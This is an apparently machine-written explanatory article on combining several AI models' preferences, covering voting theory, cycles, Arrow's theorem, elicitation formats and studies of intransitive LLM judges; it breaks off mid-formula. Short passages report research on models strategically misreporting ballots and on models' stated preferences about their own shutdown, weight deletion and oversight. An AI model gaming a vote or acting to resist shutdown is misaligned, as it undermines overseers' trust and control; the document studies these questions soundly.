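# Combining the preferences of several AI models when those preferences may be cyclic or manipulated

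## What it means to combine the preferences of several AI models

Combining the preferences of several AI models means asking each model to choose among options and then turning their answers into one decision. Committees and electorates face the same problem, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from social choice theory, the branch of economics and political theory that studies voting. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, make the problem harder in two ways. A single model's answers may contradict one another, so that no ranking fits them. The people who run or attack a model can also copy or retrain it, which nobody can do to a human voter.

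Developers use models to judge the work of other models. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Constitutional AI. A model reads some written principles and two candidate answers to a prompt, and its choice between the answers becomes training data. Any one judge has its quirks, so some evaluators use panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers the same items. For most items, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared the panel's majority answer with the majority label of 100 human annotators.

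Models also work together as agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and a team of agents has to settle on a plan. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that a growing share of models' interactions are with other models. Some models, for example, direct subordinate agents, and some review other agents' work. Few designers have given much thought to how such teams decide. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems and found that most either let one agent decide, such as a "leader", "judge" or "planner", or chose the option with the most first-choice votes.

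The remaining setting is how models themselves are treated. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promises to interview models when it retires them and to document their preferences about future models, but it does not promise to act on those preferences. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and, after the model expressed an interest in sharing its writing, gave it a newsletter. Anthropic adds that the context of an interview and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), also from January 2026, describes the values Anthropic intends for Claude and lists "several Claude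 models" among its authors. Anthropic takes feedback on that document from its current models and wants to develop "more formal mechanisms" for doing so.

Those consultations do not merge the answers of different developers' models into one verdict, but other researchers have come closer. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models from eight developers about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and freedom to leave a distressing exchange. In *Seeking feedback and collaborators for an AI welfare project*, a public health physician proposes a panel of models from different lineages to review safety tests on behalf of the models being tested. The panel would publish its opinions and dissents but could not enforce them.

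People disagree about whether AI models have preferences at all. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, holds that AI systems have no innate preferences or underlying motivations. Much of the research on combining models' answers can proceed without settling this. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use "preferences" only in an "as if" sense, meaning that the model chooses as though it had an ordering of the options, whatever goes on inside it.

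### Ballots, margins and cycles

A pairwise preference, in this behavioural sense, is a choice between two options, recorded as "A over B". A set of pairwise preferences is transitive if, whenever it contains A over B and B over C, it also contains A over C. If it is also complete, meaning it has an answer (or a tie) for every pair, it is a ranking. A set that loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is a cycle. Three options make three pairs, so a model that is not allowed to declare ties can answer in eight ways. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles in opposite directions.

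A ballot is what one model reports: a ranking, a set of pairwise choices, a set of options it approves of, or scores. All the models' ballots together form a profile. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a winner, a ranking, a score or a lottery. Many definitions of a ballot exclude cycles. For example, Zhao and colleagues define a preferential ballot as a transitive ranking. A model with cyclic preferences can still output such a ranking, but whoever counts the votes can't see the cycle from it.

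The margin of A over B is the number of models choosing A over B minus the number choosing B over A. An option that has a positive margin over every other option is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who in 1785 described how a group of voters can fail to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example. Three voters rank three options:

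- voter 1: A, B, C
- voter 2: B, C, A
- voter 3: C, A, B

Three voters can each have a consistent ranking of A, B and C while their majority preferences form a cycle. Voters 1 and 3 put A over B, voters 1 and 2 put B over C, and voters 2 and 3 put C over A, so each comparison goes 2 to 1. The same thing can happen when raters compare AI agents. The worked example in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) records each rater's choices in a table, with 1 where the row option beats the column option and −1 where it loses. Averaging the three tables gives 1/3 for A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that none of the individual tables contains.

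In Condorcet's paradox, the group's preferences are cyclic but each voter's are not, so each voter has a best option and would choose it if deciding alone. A voter whose own preferences are cyclic has no best option, because whatever it picks, it prefers something else. Researchers have measured cycles of this kind in language models, and Chawla and colleagues argue that some of them arise as Condorcet's does, from several consistent orderings inside one model.

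### A running example

For example, three models might compare options A, B and C. Model 1 has cyclic preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Model 2 ranks the options A, B, C. Model 3 ranks them B, C, A.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Majority | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | B | A over B, 2 to 1 | 1 |
| B or C | B | B | B | B over C, 3 to 0 | 3 |
| C or A | C | A | C | C over A, 2 to 1 | 1 |

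The majorities form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. This happens because model 1's own preferences are cyclic. Models 2 and 3 have "single-peaked" preferences, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Suppose A, B and C are a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive plan. Model 2 prefers cheaper plans, while model 3 likes the mid-priced plan best and the cheap one least. Each has a favourite point on the line from cheap to expensive and likes options less as they move away from it in either direction. Black proved that an odd number of voters with single-peaked rankings along the same line never produce a majority cycle. Model 1's cyclic preferences have no peak, but the group would have had a Condorcet winner if the third voter had also been single-peaked along this line.

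The example differs from Condorcet's by only one answer. If model 1 had preferred C to B instead of B to C, its ballot would be the ranking C, A, B. The three ballots would then be exactly those of the classic paradox, and the majority preferences would still form a cycle. If model 1 had instead preferred A to C, its ranking would be A, B, C, and A would win both its comparisons. If it had preferred B to A instead of A to B, B would win. So anyone who treats model 1's cycle as a mistake and corrects it decides the outcome by choosing which answer to correct.

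### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule, including majority voting, always turns the ballots into a sensible ranking, if "sensible" means meeting five conditions that each look mild on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them more formally as follows.

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings that the voters might have.
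- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ordering of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two, and not on where they place a third.

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Condorcet's example shows that pairwise majority voting does not always produce a ranking. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to give up the last condition, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the other ways out lead to dictators, small ruling groups or voters with a veto. Giving it up allows many rules, which can produce different results. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters, all with transitive rankings, on which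 three well-known rules produce three different winners. A related result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, concerns the opportunities such rules leave for voters to misreport their preferences.

Arrow assumed that each voter's preferences are connected (the voter can compare any two options) and transitive. Model 1's preferences are not transitive, but Arrow's theorem still applies, because a rule that accepts cyclic ballots must also handle profiles that contain none, and his proof covers those unchanged. Cyclic voters make the problem worse. If all three voters were copies of model 1, respecting unanimity would require A over B, B over C and C over A in the result. That is not a ranking, so unanimity and the requirement of a ranking would conflict even without the rest of Arrow's conditions. Even dictatorship, which meets Arrow's other conditions when voters are transitive, would fail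 if the dictator were cyclic, because the result would contain the same cycle. A designer who admits cyclic ballots must therefore give up another requirement, most obviously that the result be a full ranking. The rule could instead be required only to pick one winner, or to draw one by lot.

### Finding a correct answer and representing interests

What counts as a good result depends on what the vote is for. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two US cities has more people and which of two jokes is funnier. The models' choices are evidence about the correct answer to the city question. Since the joke question has no correct answer, a vote on it can at best represent the tastes of the people who will hear the jokes.

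If the options have a true order, a cycle means that at least one of the majorities is wrong. In the running example, the unanimous preference for B over C is the least likely of the three to be wrong, provided the models are about equally reliable and err independently. On that assumption of a true order, the case for using several models rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. On a yes-or-no question, if independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 78 per cent of the time and a majority of nine about 90 per cent. Independence is the weak point, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli found that the best single judge matched or beat the nine-model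 majority on all three main datasets.

A designer who wants accurate answers may weight the models by their track record, drop the weak ones or follow the best one alone, which makes that model a dictator in the social choice sense. None of this would be acceptable if the ballots represented stakeholders' interests. A stakeholder who gets facts wrong still has a claim to be heard, and a cycle in their ballot need not be an error. Whether a lottery makes sense also depends on the question. When there is a correct answer, choosing at random between a likely answer and an unlikely one reduces accuracy. On a controversial question, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may count against always giving the same response, since any one response leaves some considerations out.

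Some settings involve both aims. Panels of judges mostly seek correct verdicts, but when they rate jokes or style they represent the tastes of human readers. A team of agents may have to estimate which plan will finish on time, which is a matter of fact, and also decide whose deadline should come first. Consulting models about their own treatment is, if anything, representation, and Suleyman's objection matters here. If a model's answers express no interests, giving them equal weight does not make the result fairer to anyone, though its answers could still be useful evidence on a factual question.

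### Four kinds of distortion

Even a rule that suits its purpose can give a bad result if someone interferes with the vote. A model may misreport its preferences to get a result it prefers. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether models do this by giving a model a "true" ranking, the other voters' ballots and the voting rule, and asking it for a ballot. Someone may also change who votes. In the running example, adding two copies of model 2 would make A the Condorcet winner, by 4 to 1 over B and 3 to 2 over C. Whoever controls the agenda can exploit a cycle. If the three models vote first on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins, although all three models chose B over C. Finally, someone may retrain a model or reword its input. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a change of framing alone shifted what models reported about themselves.

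## How a model's preferences are elicited and how far the question shapes the answer

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. To get a ballot from a model, researchers therefore ask about each pair of options many times, in several forms, and record how often the model chooses each option. This corrects fairly well for small effects, such as the order of the options, but much less for the format of the question, such as whether the model chooses between two outcomes or decides how many points it would give up to avoid one.

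### From single answers to choice frequencies

Researchers usually give the model a forced choice, in which the prompt describes two options and the model must reply with the label of one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) described pairs of outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". Chawla and colleagues asked about all 1,225 pairs of the 50 items in each subject area. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so asking about every pair soon takes a lot of computation. *Utility Engineering* used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of its 500 outcomes. After a random first batch, it concentrated on pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated scores and had appeared in few comparisons.

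Each pair of options has to appear in both orders, because many models favour the option in a particular position. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models to compare possible answers to exam questions. The models made the same choice in both orders for only 67 to 83 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Mazeika and colleagues found the effect to be rarer in larger models and argue that it expresses indifference between the options. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but not when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the averaged answers fitted a single set of scores better. The better fit is a good reason to average, but it is weaker evidence of indifference,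 since averaging would also cancel a simple bias towards one position.

Chawla and colleagues also worded each question four ways without changing its meaning and gave the options random labels, in case a model favours a phrase or a letter. They repeated every question because a language model's output is partly random, so its answer to the same prompt can vary. With four wordings, two orders and, say, five repetitions, each pair gets 40 answers. If the model picks A in 30 of them, its choice frequency for A against B is 75 per cent, and its ballot records A over B.

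These controls do not make the answers transitive. When Chawla and colleagues repeated their test within a single wording and order, every model's answers in every subject area still differed from what one ranking with random noise could produce. Order and wording effects therefore do not fully explain cycles.

A forced choice also records a preference where the model may have none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of replies were neutral in one of these ways. The researchers then compared each model's stated ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two (1 means the same order, 0 no relation)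 rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral replies and left them out of the stated ranking. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, many nearly always were. The correlation then fell to around zero or below, because too few choices remained to rank the values.

Models may also refuse to choose. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) retried each question up to 100 times and made the models begin their replies with a statement of compliance. Without that statement, all five models refused to give donation advice more often when they liked the possible recipients less. Dropping refusals from a ballot therefore removes some comparisons more often than others, while retrying until the model answers counts an abstention as a vote.

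### From frequencies to scores

Some aggregation rules use the pairwise frequencies directly. Others need one score per option, and a standard way to get it is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option *i* a score θᵢ and sets the probability of choosing *i* over *j* to

P(*i* over *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so one of them can be set to 0.

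Suppose a language model answers 20 questions about each pair of options A, B and C, and picks A over B 15 times and B over C 15 times. Those odds are 3 to 1, so exp(θ) must be three times as large for A as for B, and three times as large for B as for C. If exp(θ) is 1 for C, it is 3 for B and 9 for A, and the scores θ are about 0, 1.1 and 2.2. The formula then predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 18 answers out of 20. If the language model does pick A over C 18 times, the three scores reproduce its answers exactly.

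Now suppose it picks C over A 15 times instead. Its preferences form a cycle, and each option wins 20 of its 40 comparisons. When every pair has the same number of answers, the best-fitting scores depend only on each option's total wins, so all three scores are equal and the formula predicts an even split for every pair. The language model preferred one option 75 per cent of the time in each pair, but it gets the same scores as a model that is indifferent between all three. If a designer passes only these scores to an aggregation rule, the rule cannot take the cycle into account.

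Mazeika and colleagues used a related method, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each option an average score and a spread. It cannot represent a cycle either, because it always predicts a majority for the option with the higher average. So the better its scores predict choices left out of the fitting, the closer the preferences are to a ranking. For GPT-4o, the scores predicted 92 per cent of these choices, compared with about 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random.

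### The same outcomes in five formats

A good fit within one format leaves open whether another format would give the same scores. In August 2026 Hung kept the outcomes and the models fixed and changed only the format. The eight models answered about each of the 15 outcomes, all of which concerned their own treatment, five times in each of five formats:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose
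- a points game in which one option also brings about the outcome, at an intensity stated as a number
- the same game with the intensity stated in words
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another

Hung turned the answers into a score for each outcome and put the scores from every model and format on a common scale. A model's 15 scores make up its profile, which records the outcomes it accepts more readily than others. The analysis then splits the variance of the scores into parts. Three of them bear on how one model differs from another:

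- *S* = 0.0279, differences between models' profiles that stay the same across formats
- *F* = 0.1963, differences between models' profiles that change with the format
- *R* = 0.3279, variation between repetitions of the same question

With *n* formats and *r* repetitions, the generalisability coefficient is

*G* = *S* / (*S* + *F*/*n* + *R*/(*nr*)).

The coefficient estimates the share of the variance in measured differences between models that would recur if someone repeated the study with other formats of the same general kind. For five formats and five repetitions it is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348. For one format and one repetition it is 0.051. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for measurements used to decide individual cases, would take about 38 formats at five repetitions each. Starting from five of each, doubling the repetitions raises the coefficient only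 to 0.378, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.516.

This coefficient leaves out whatever the models have in common, which strongly affects a panel's verdict. In Hung's data, the differences between outcomes that all models share have a variance of 0.188 for the part that holds in every format and 0.312 for the part that changes with the format. On those figures, even if a very large panel answered in a single format, less than two-fifths of the variance in its average profile would carry over to other formats. Adding models does not help, because the format shifts their answers together.

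Formats with similar questions gave similar results. Forced choices and predicted choices produced almost identical average profiles, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two points games correlated at 0.86. But forced choices had almost no correlation with the numerical game (0.01) and a weak negative correlation with the verbal game (−0.29). Hung, who wrote part of the verbal game's wording, notes that a reversed scale in that wording could explain the negative correlation. It would not explain the near-zero correlation with the numerical game.

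Some preferences carried over much better than the average. For single outcomes, the coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight and above 0.7 for criticism and for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing interaction, and memory across conversations. The zeros mean that Hung could not separate any stable difference between the models from noise, not that models are indifferent to deletion.

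The main coefficient uses only five of the eight models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes (a differently trained version of Llama) had too many gaps in their data. Claude refused 18 per cent of the questions, and its scored answers about trading rates were all exactly zero. Five formats, two of them near-duplicates, are also too few to estimate precisely how much formats in general differ, so the figure of 38 is rough. The evidence that format matters is stronger. Of the variance specific to individual models, 87.6 per cent changed with the format, while 200 simulated studies without any format effect never gave more than 44 per cent. Removing any one format or model left the figure between 78 and 93 per cent.

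Hung did not vary the wording within a format or the setting in which the model worked. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did vary the setting in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. According to Hung, the rates at which their models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

### Why studies of coherence disagree

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether models have coherent preferences, and most used different formats. Mazeika and colleagues found high coherence using forced choices, but Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found little using a points game. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared the interests that models stated with what they then chose to read. Slama and colleagues tested whether models' stated preferences predict their advice and performance.

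| Study | Design | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models; forced choices among 500 outcomes | Fewer than 1% of sampled triples form cycles in the largest models |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | 8 models; a points game with five threats (such as shutdown) and one reward (free time), at intensities from 0 to 10 | Meaningful coherence in 5 of 48 combinations of model and category (10.4%); no detectable trade-off in 26 (54.2%) |
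| Tagliabue and Dung | 3 Claude models; four rooms of letters, one on topics the model had named; entry free, costly or rewarded | With free entry, the named topics made up 42% of Opus 4's reading, 55% of Sonnet 4's and 26% of Sonnet 3.7's |
| Slama and colleagues | 5 models; pairwise choices and direct rankings of possible donation recipients, then advice and tasks | The two rankings correlate at 0.91 to 0.92; preferences predict advice well but performance only patchily |

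A cycle rate below 1 per cent is low, since coin flips would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. But 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, and even 0.1 per cent of those is more than 20,000 cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, and when they added typing errors, changed the option labels, rephrased the question or inserted long stretches of unrelated software logs. All these checks kept the forced-choice format, so they are compatible with Hung's result that answers agreed within a family of formats but not across families.

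The low figures from the points game are better evidence that smooth trade-offs are rare than that most combinations lack any preference. In each round the model could take one, two or three points, and taking three also triggered the threat. Mikaelson and colleagues counted a combination as meaningfully coherent if the model's choices shifted substantially and steadily in one direction as the threat or reward grew. One combination shifted smoothly and four switched at a threshold. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3 per cent, which is the share of the four threshold cases alone.) This standard is strict. GPT-4o's choices under threat of deletion moved across the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent, but the researchers classed the trade-off as weak because the movement was not steady. "No trade-off" also includes models whose choices never changed, which was true of Claude Opus 4.1 in four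 of the six categories. A model that always takes the most points is perfectly consistent, and its choices show only that nothing on offer outweighed a point.

Tagliabue and Dung found that behaviour matched stated interests in Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but hardly at all in Sonnet 3.7. The match weakened when the favourite room paid 2 coins and a room full of criticism paid 20. The favourite's share then fell to 33 per cent for Opus 4 and 25 per cent, the level expected by chance, for Sonnet 4. It is hard to tell what the models were giving up, because the coins had no stated use and a model could collect them without reading anything. Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a wellbeing questionnaire with possible totals from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average total rose from 178 to 204 when the prompt asked for the reply in a code block, although repeated runs of the same prompt typically varied by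 only about 5 points. So wording that doesn't change a question's meaning can still change the answer considerably, at least for self-ratings.

The strongest evidence that a model's preferences agree across question formats comes from Slama and colleagues. Models' answers about which of two recipients a user should donate to correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with their answers about which one they preferred, which is not surprising because the questions are so similar. Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients is a more distinct task, and it still correlated with the preference rankings at 0.80 to 0.91. Preferences about outside causes may be more stable than preferences about a model's own treatment. The models' preferences among recipients had little effect on their work. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients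 they preferred, one tended the other way and two showed no relation. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks, though their tests could have missed a small one.

### What an aggregation rule can assume

If the format stays fixed and the designer averages over option orders, wordings and repetitions, a capable model will usually give fairly repeatable choice frequencies with few cycles. However, some recorded preferences may be only forced answers, the ballot may not be a ranking, and another format might produce a different ballot. It is therefore safer to give the aggregation rule the choice frequency for each pair of options than a ranking or a single score per option. The rule can then treat a frequency near 50 per cent as a tie and a missing answer as an abstention.

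Averaging over formats removes the problem only if the formats are imperfect measures of the same preference and their errors are unrelated. Hung's projection to 38 formats depends on both assumptions. They are easier to defend when a question has a correct answer, because the designer can check which formats lead to more correct choices. The designer can't make that check for a model's preferences about its own shutdown.

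If different question formats bring out different preferences, averaging the model's choices across formats hides the disagreement. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 per cent of the time in one format and 10 per cent in another. The average is 50 per cent, the same as for a model with no preference in either format. Averaging can also create a cycle. If three formats yield the three rankings in Condorcet's example, the model's pooled choices form the same cycle, with formats in place of voters.

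Whoever chooses which question formats to pool influences the result. A plain average of Hung's five formats, for example, would count the forced choice almost twice, because the predicted choice nearly duplicates it. A designer can check how much this matters by applying the aggregation rule to each format separately before pooling. If the same option wins every time, the decision does not depend on which of those formats the designer uses. If the winner changes, the pooled result partly reflects the selection of formats, and anyone who publishes it should publish the separate results too.

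## Why a single model's preferences form cycles, and whether to remove them

Some of a model's preferences form cycles even when the designer keeps the question format fixed and repeats each question many times. The designer can use an aggregation rule that accepts cycles, or first convert the preferences into a ranking. Converting them makes sense if the cycle is a random error, but it discards part of what the model prefers if the model chooses by several conflicting standards.

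### How often models cycle

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured cycles in the preferences of two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge read an instruction from AlpacaEval, a collection of varied user requests, and chose the better of two models' answers. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each choice. They then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences were intransitive.

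| Strength of the three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between them | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| One strong, two closely matched below it | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Two closely matched, one weaker | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All closely matched | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles roughly doubled when the models it was judging were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate barely changed and stayed close to the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. Swapping the order of two answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three choices on more than 96 per cent of instructions, so it was mostly responding to position. Both judges are now several generations old, and the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested formed cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of triples.

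A count of cycles doesn't distinguish slight inconsistency from severe inconsistency. If a judge always picks A over B and B over C, the count is the same whether it picks A over C 49 per cent of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how inconsistent the judge was. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score, to predict the frequency for each pair from the frequencies for the other two. They then averaged the differences between the predicted and observed frequencies, using a standard measure that is zero when the two agree. GPT-4-Turbo's average was 0.112 when the models it judged had clear gaps between them and 0.143 when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was about 0.26 in both cases.

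When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models they compared. Smaller inconsistencies remained, and these affect evaluators who rank models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues made 20 such rankings, one for each possible opponent, and only 20 per cent of the models kept the same place in all of them.

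Models cycle less when they choose between simple gambles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set, the first gamble pays $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, the last pays $4.00 with a probability of 11/24, and three others lie between them. The researchers collected 60,000 choices and checked them against two definitions of transitivity for a chooser whose answers vary:

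- Weak stochastic transitivity: if the model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time.
- The mixture model: the frequencies are ones that a chooser could produce by drawing a transitive ranking at random for each answer.

Of 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, and ten of those gave it against the mixture model. All 11 involved versions that Meta had trained further for chat or following instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each test used only 20 answers per pair, so it could have missed small violations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles in models' choices between investment portfolios, although changing a portfolio's label or position often changed the choice.

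Some published figures look much higher but are consistent with the low rates per triple, because they count the problems or answers affected by cycles. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each question and found at least one cycle for 64 per cent of the programming problems and 38 per cent of the mathematics problems. Ten answers make 120 triples, so if triples cycled independently, a rate of about 0.85 per cent per triple would be enough to give 64 per cent of problems a cycle. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68 per cent of answers belonged to a cyclic group when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. A single cycle can include many answers, and the count also includes inconsistent ties, such as A tied with B and B tied with C but A preferred to C.

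### Noise around a single ordering

A model with one consistent ordering will still produce some cycles if its answers vary at random. Suppose it picks A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 75 per cent and A over C 90 per cent, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for evenly spaced scores. If each question is asked once, the chance of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6 per cent. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so the chance of getting a cycle is about 11 per cent. As the scores get closer together, this figure rises towards 25 per cent, the rate if every answer were a coin flip.

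Noise therefore explains why GPT-4-Turbo cycled more often among closely matched answers. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that close pairs account for most of judges' inconsistency, and that even a well-calibrated judge is often inconsistent on them.

Noise of this kind averages out, however. With enough repetitions, the frequencies in the example settle near 75, 75 and 90 per cent, which contain no cycle. They also satisfy a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. Writing *p*(*i*, *j*) for the frequency with which the model picks *i* over *j*, the condition is

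*p*(*i*, *k*) ≥ max(*p*(*i*, *j*), *p*(*j*, *k*)) whenever *p*(*i*, *j*) and *p*(*j*, *k*) are both at least ½.

The score gap between *i* and *k* is the sum of the gaps between *i* and *j* and between *j* and *k*, so it is at least as large as either. If the same kind of noise affects every option, a larger gap never makes a win less frequent, so *i* beats *k* at least as often as *i* beats *j* or *j* beats *k*. This condition is stricter than a ban on cycles. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time, B beats C 75 per cent of the time and A beats C 60 per cent of the time, there is no cycle, but the condition fails because 60 is less than 75.

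Chawla and colleagues tested this condition on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Besides the questions about city populations and jokes, they asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life and used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. For every three items, they calculated how far *p*(*i*, *k*) fell short of the larger of the other two frequencies, or zero if it did not, and averaged the results.

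Chance alone produces some shortfall, even in a model with a single ordering. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their overall win rates. The curve could take any shape in which a larger difference never meant a less frequent win. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it and compared the real shortfall with the simulated ones. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was too large for chance to explain. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

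The size of the effect varies a great deal. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the typical shortfall beyond what noise explains was 0.02 percentage points, which is detectable but too small to matter in practice. For the same model on the Moral Machine it was 8.6 points, and for OLMo 3 7B it was 9.2.

The test also assumes that every option's score is equally noisy. If a model is less sure about some options than others, it can violate strong stochastic transitivity even with a single ordering. For example, a model may be certain that A is slightly better than B but have only a vague idea of how good C is. It may then pick A over B nearly always but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, even though it ranks C last. But unequal noise that is as likely to raise a score as to lower it does not produce cycles that survive many repetitions. Unequal noise could therefore explain some of the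 shortfalls, but not the loop of athlete, executive and old woman.

### Several criteria in one comparison

A model may also compare options on several criteria at once. Yu and colleagues give an example with three answers to an open-ended question:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Vividness | C | A | B |
| Richness | B | C | A |

A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. The three rows are the rankings from Condorcet's example, with criteria in place of voters.

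Cycles can also arise when a chooser ignores small differences. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* recounts a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky that used the gambles described above. A sizeable group of people preferred the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but preferred the better odds when choosing between the first and the last, where the difference in probability was much larger. In Song and colleagues' study, Llama models given the same gambles rarely behaved this way.

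The evidence that conflicting criteria cause cycles in language models' preferences is indirect. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the answers never changed its preference. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its bias towards answers in one position but increased its cycles. Position bias therefore can't be the whole cause, and the researchers suspect that the model's criteria sometimes work like rock, paper, scissors.

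Criteria often conflict in the material that models judge. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes one such conflict in deciding whom to help first. Policies often put the most vulnerable first, but case workers are assessed on results that favour helping the people who would benefit most. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters on which language model is better, and found that cycles were widespread. However, it counted an exam subject as cyclic if any combination of three measures produced a cycle, which is an easy test to meet. These findings show that criteria conflict, but not that a judge decides by counting how many criteria favour each option.

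### Several orderings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues argue that a model's preferences form cycles because each of its answers draws on one of several transitive orderings. Pooling these answers can create cycles, just as pooling the preferences of different voters can. They point out that language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values and that later training adds feedback from many annotators.

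Their formula extends the Bradley–Terry model to several orderings, numbered *k*:

P(*i* over *j*) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) exp(θᵢₖ) / (exp(θᵢₖ) + exp(θⱼₖ))].

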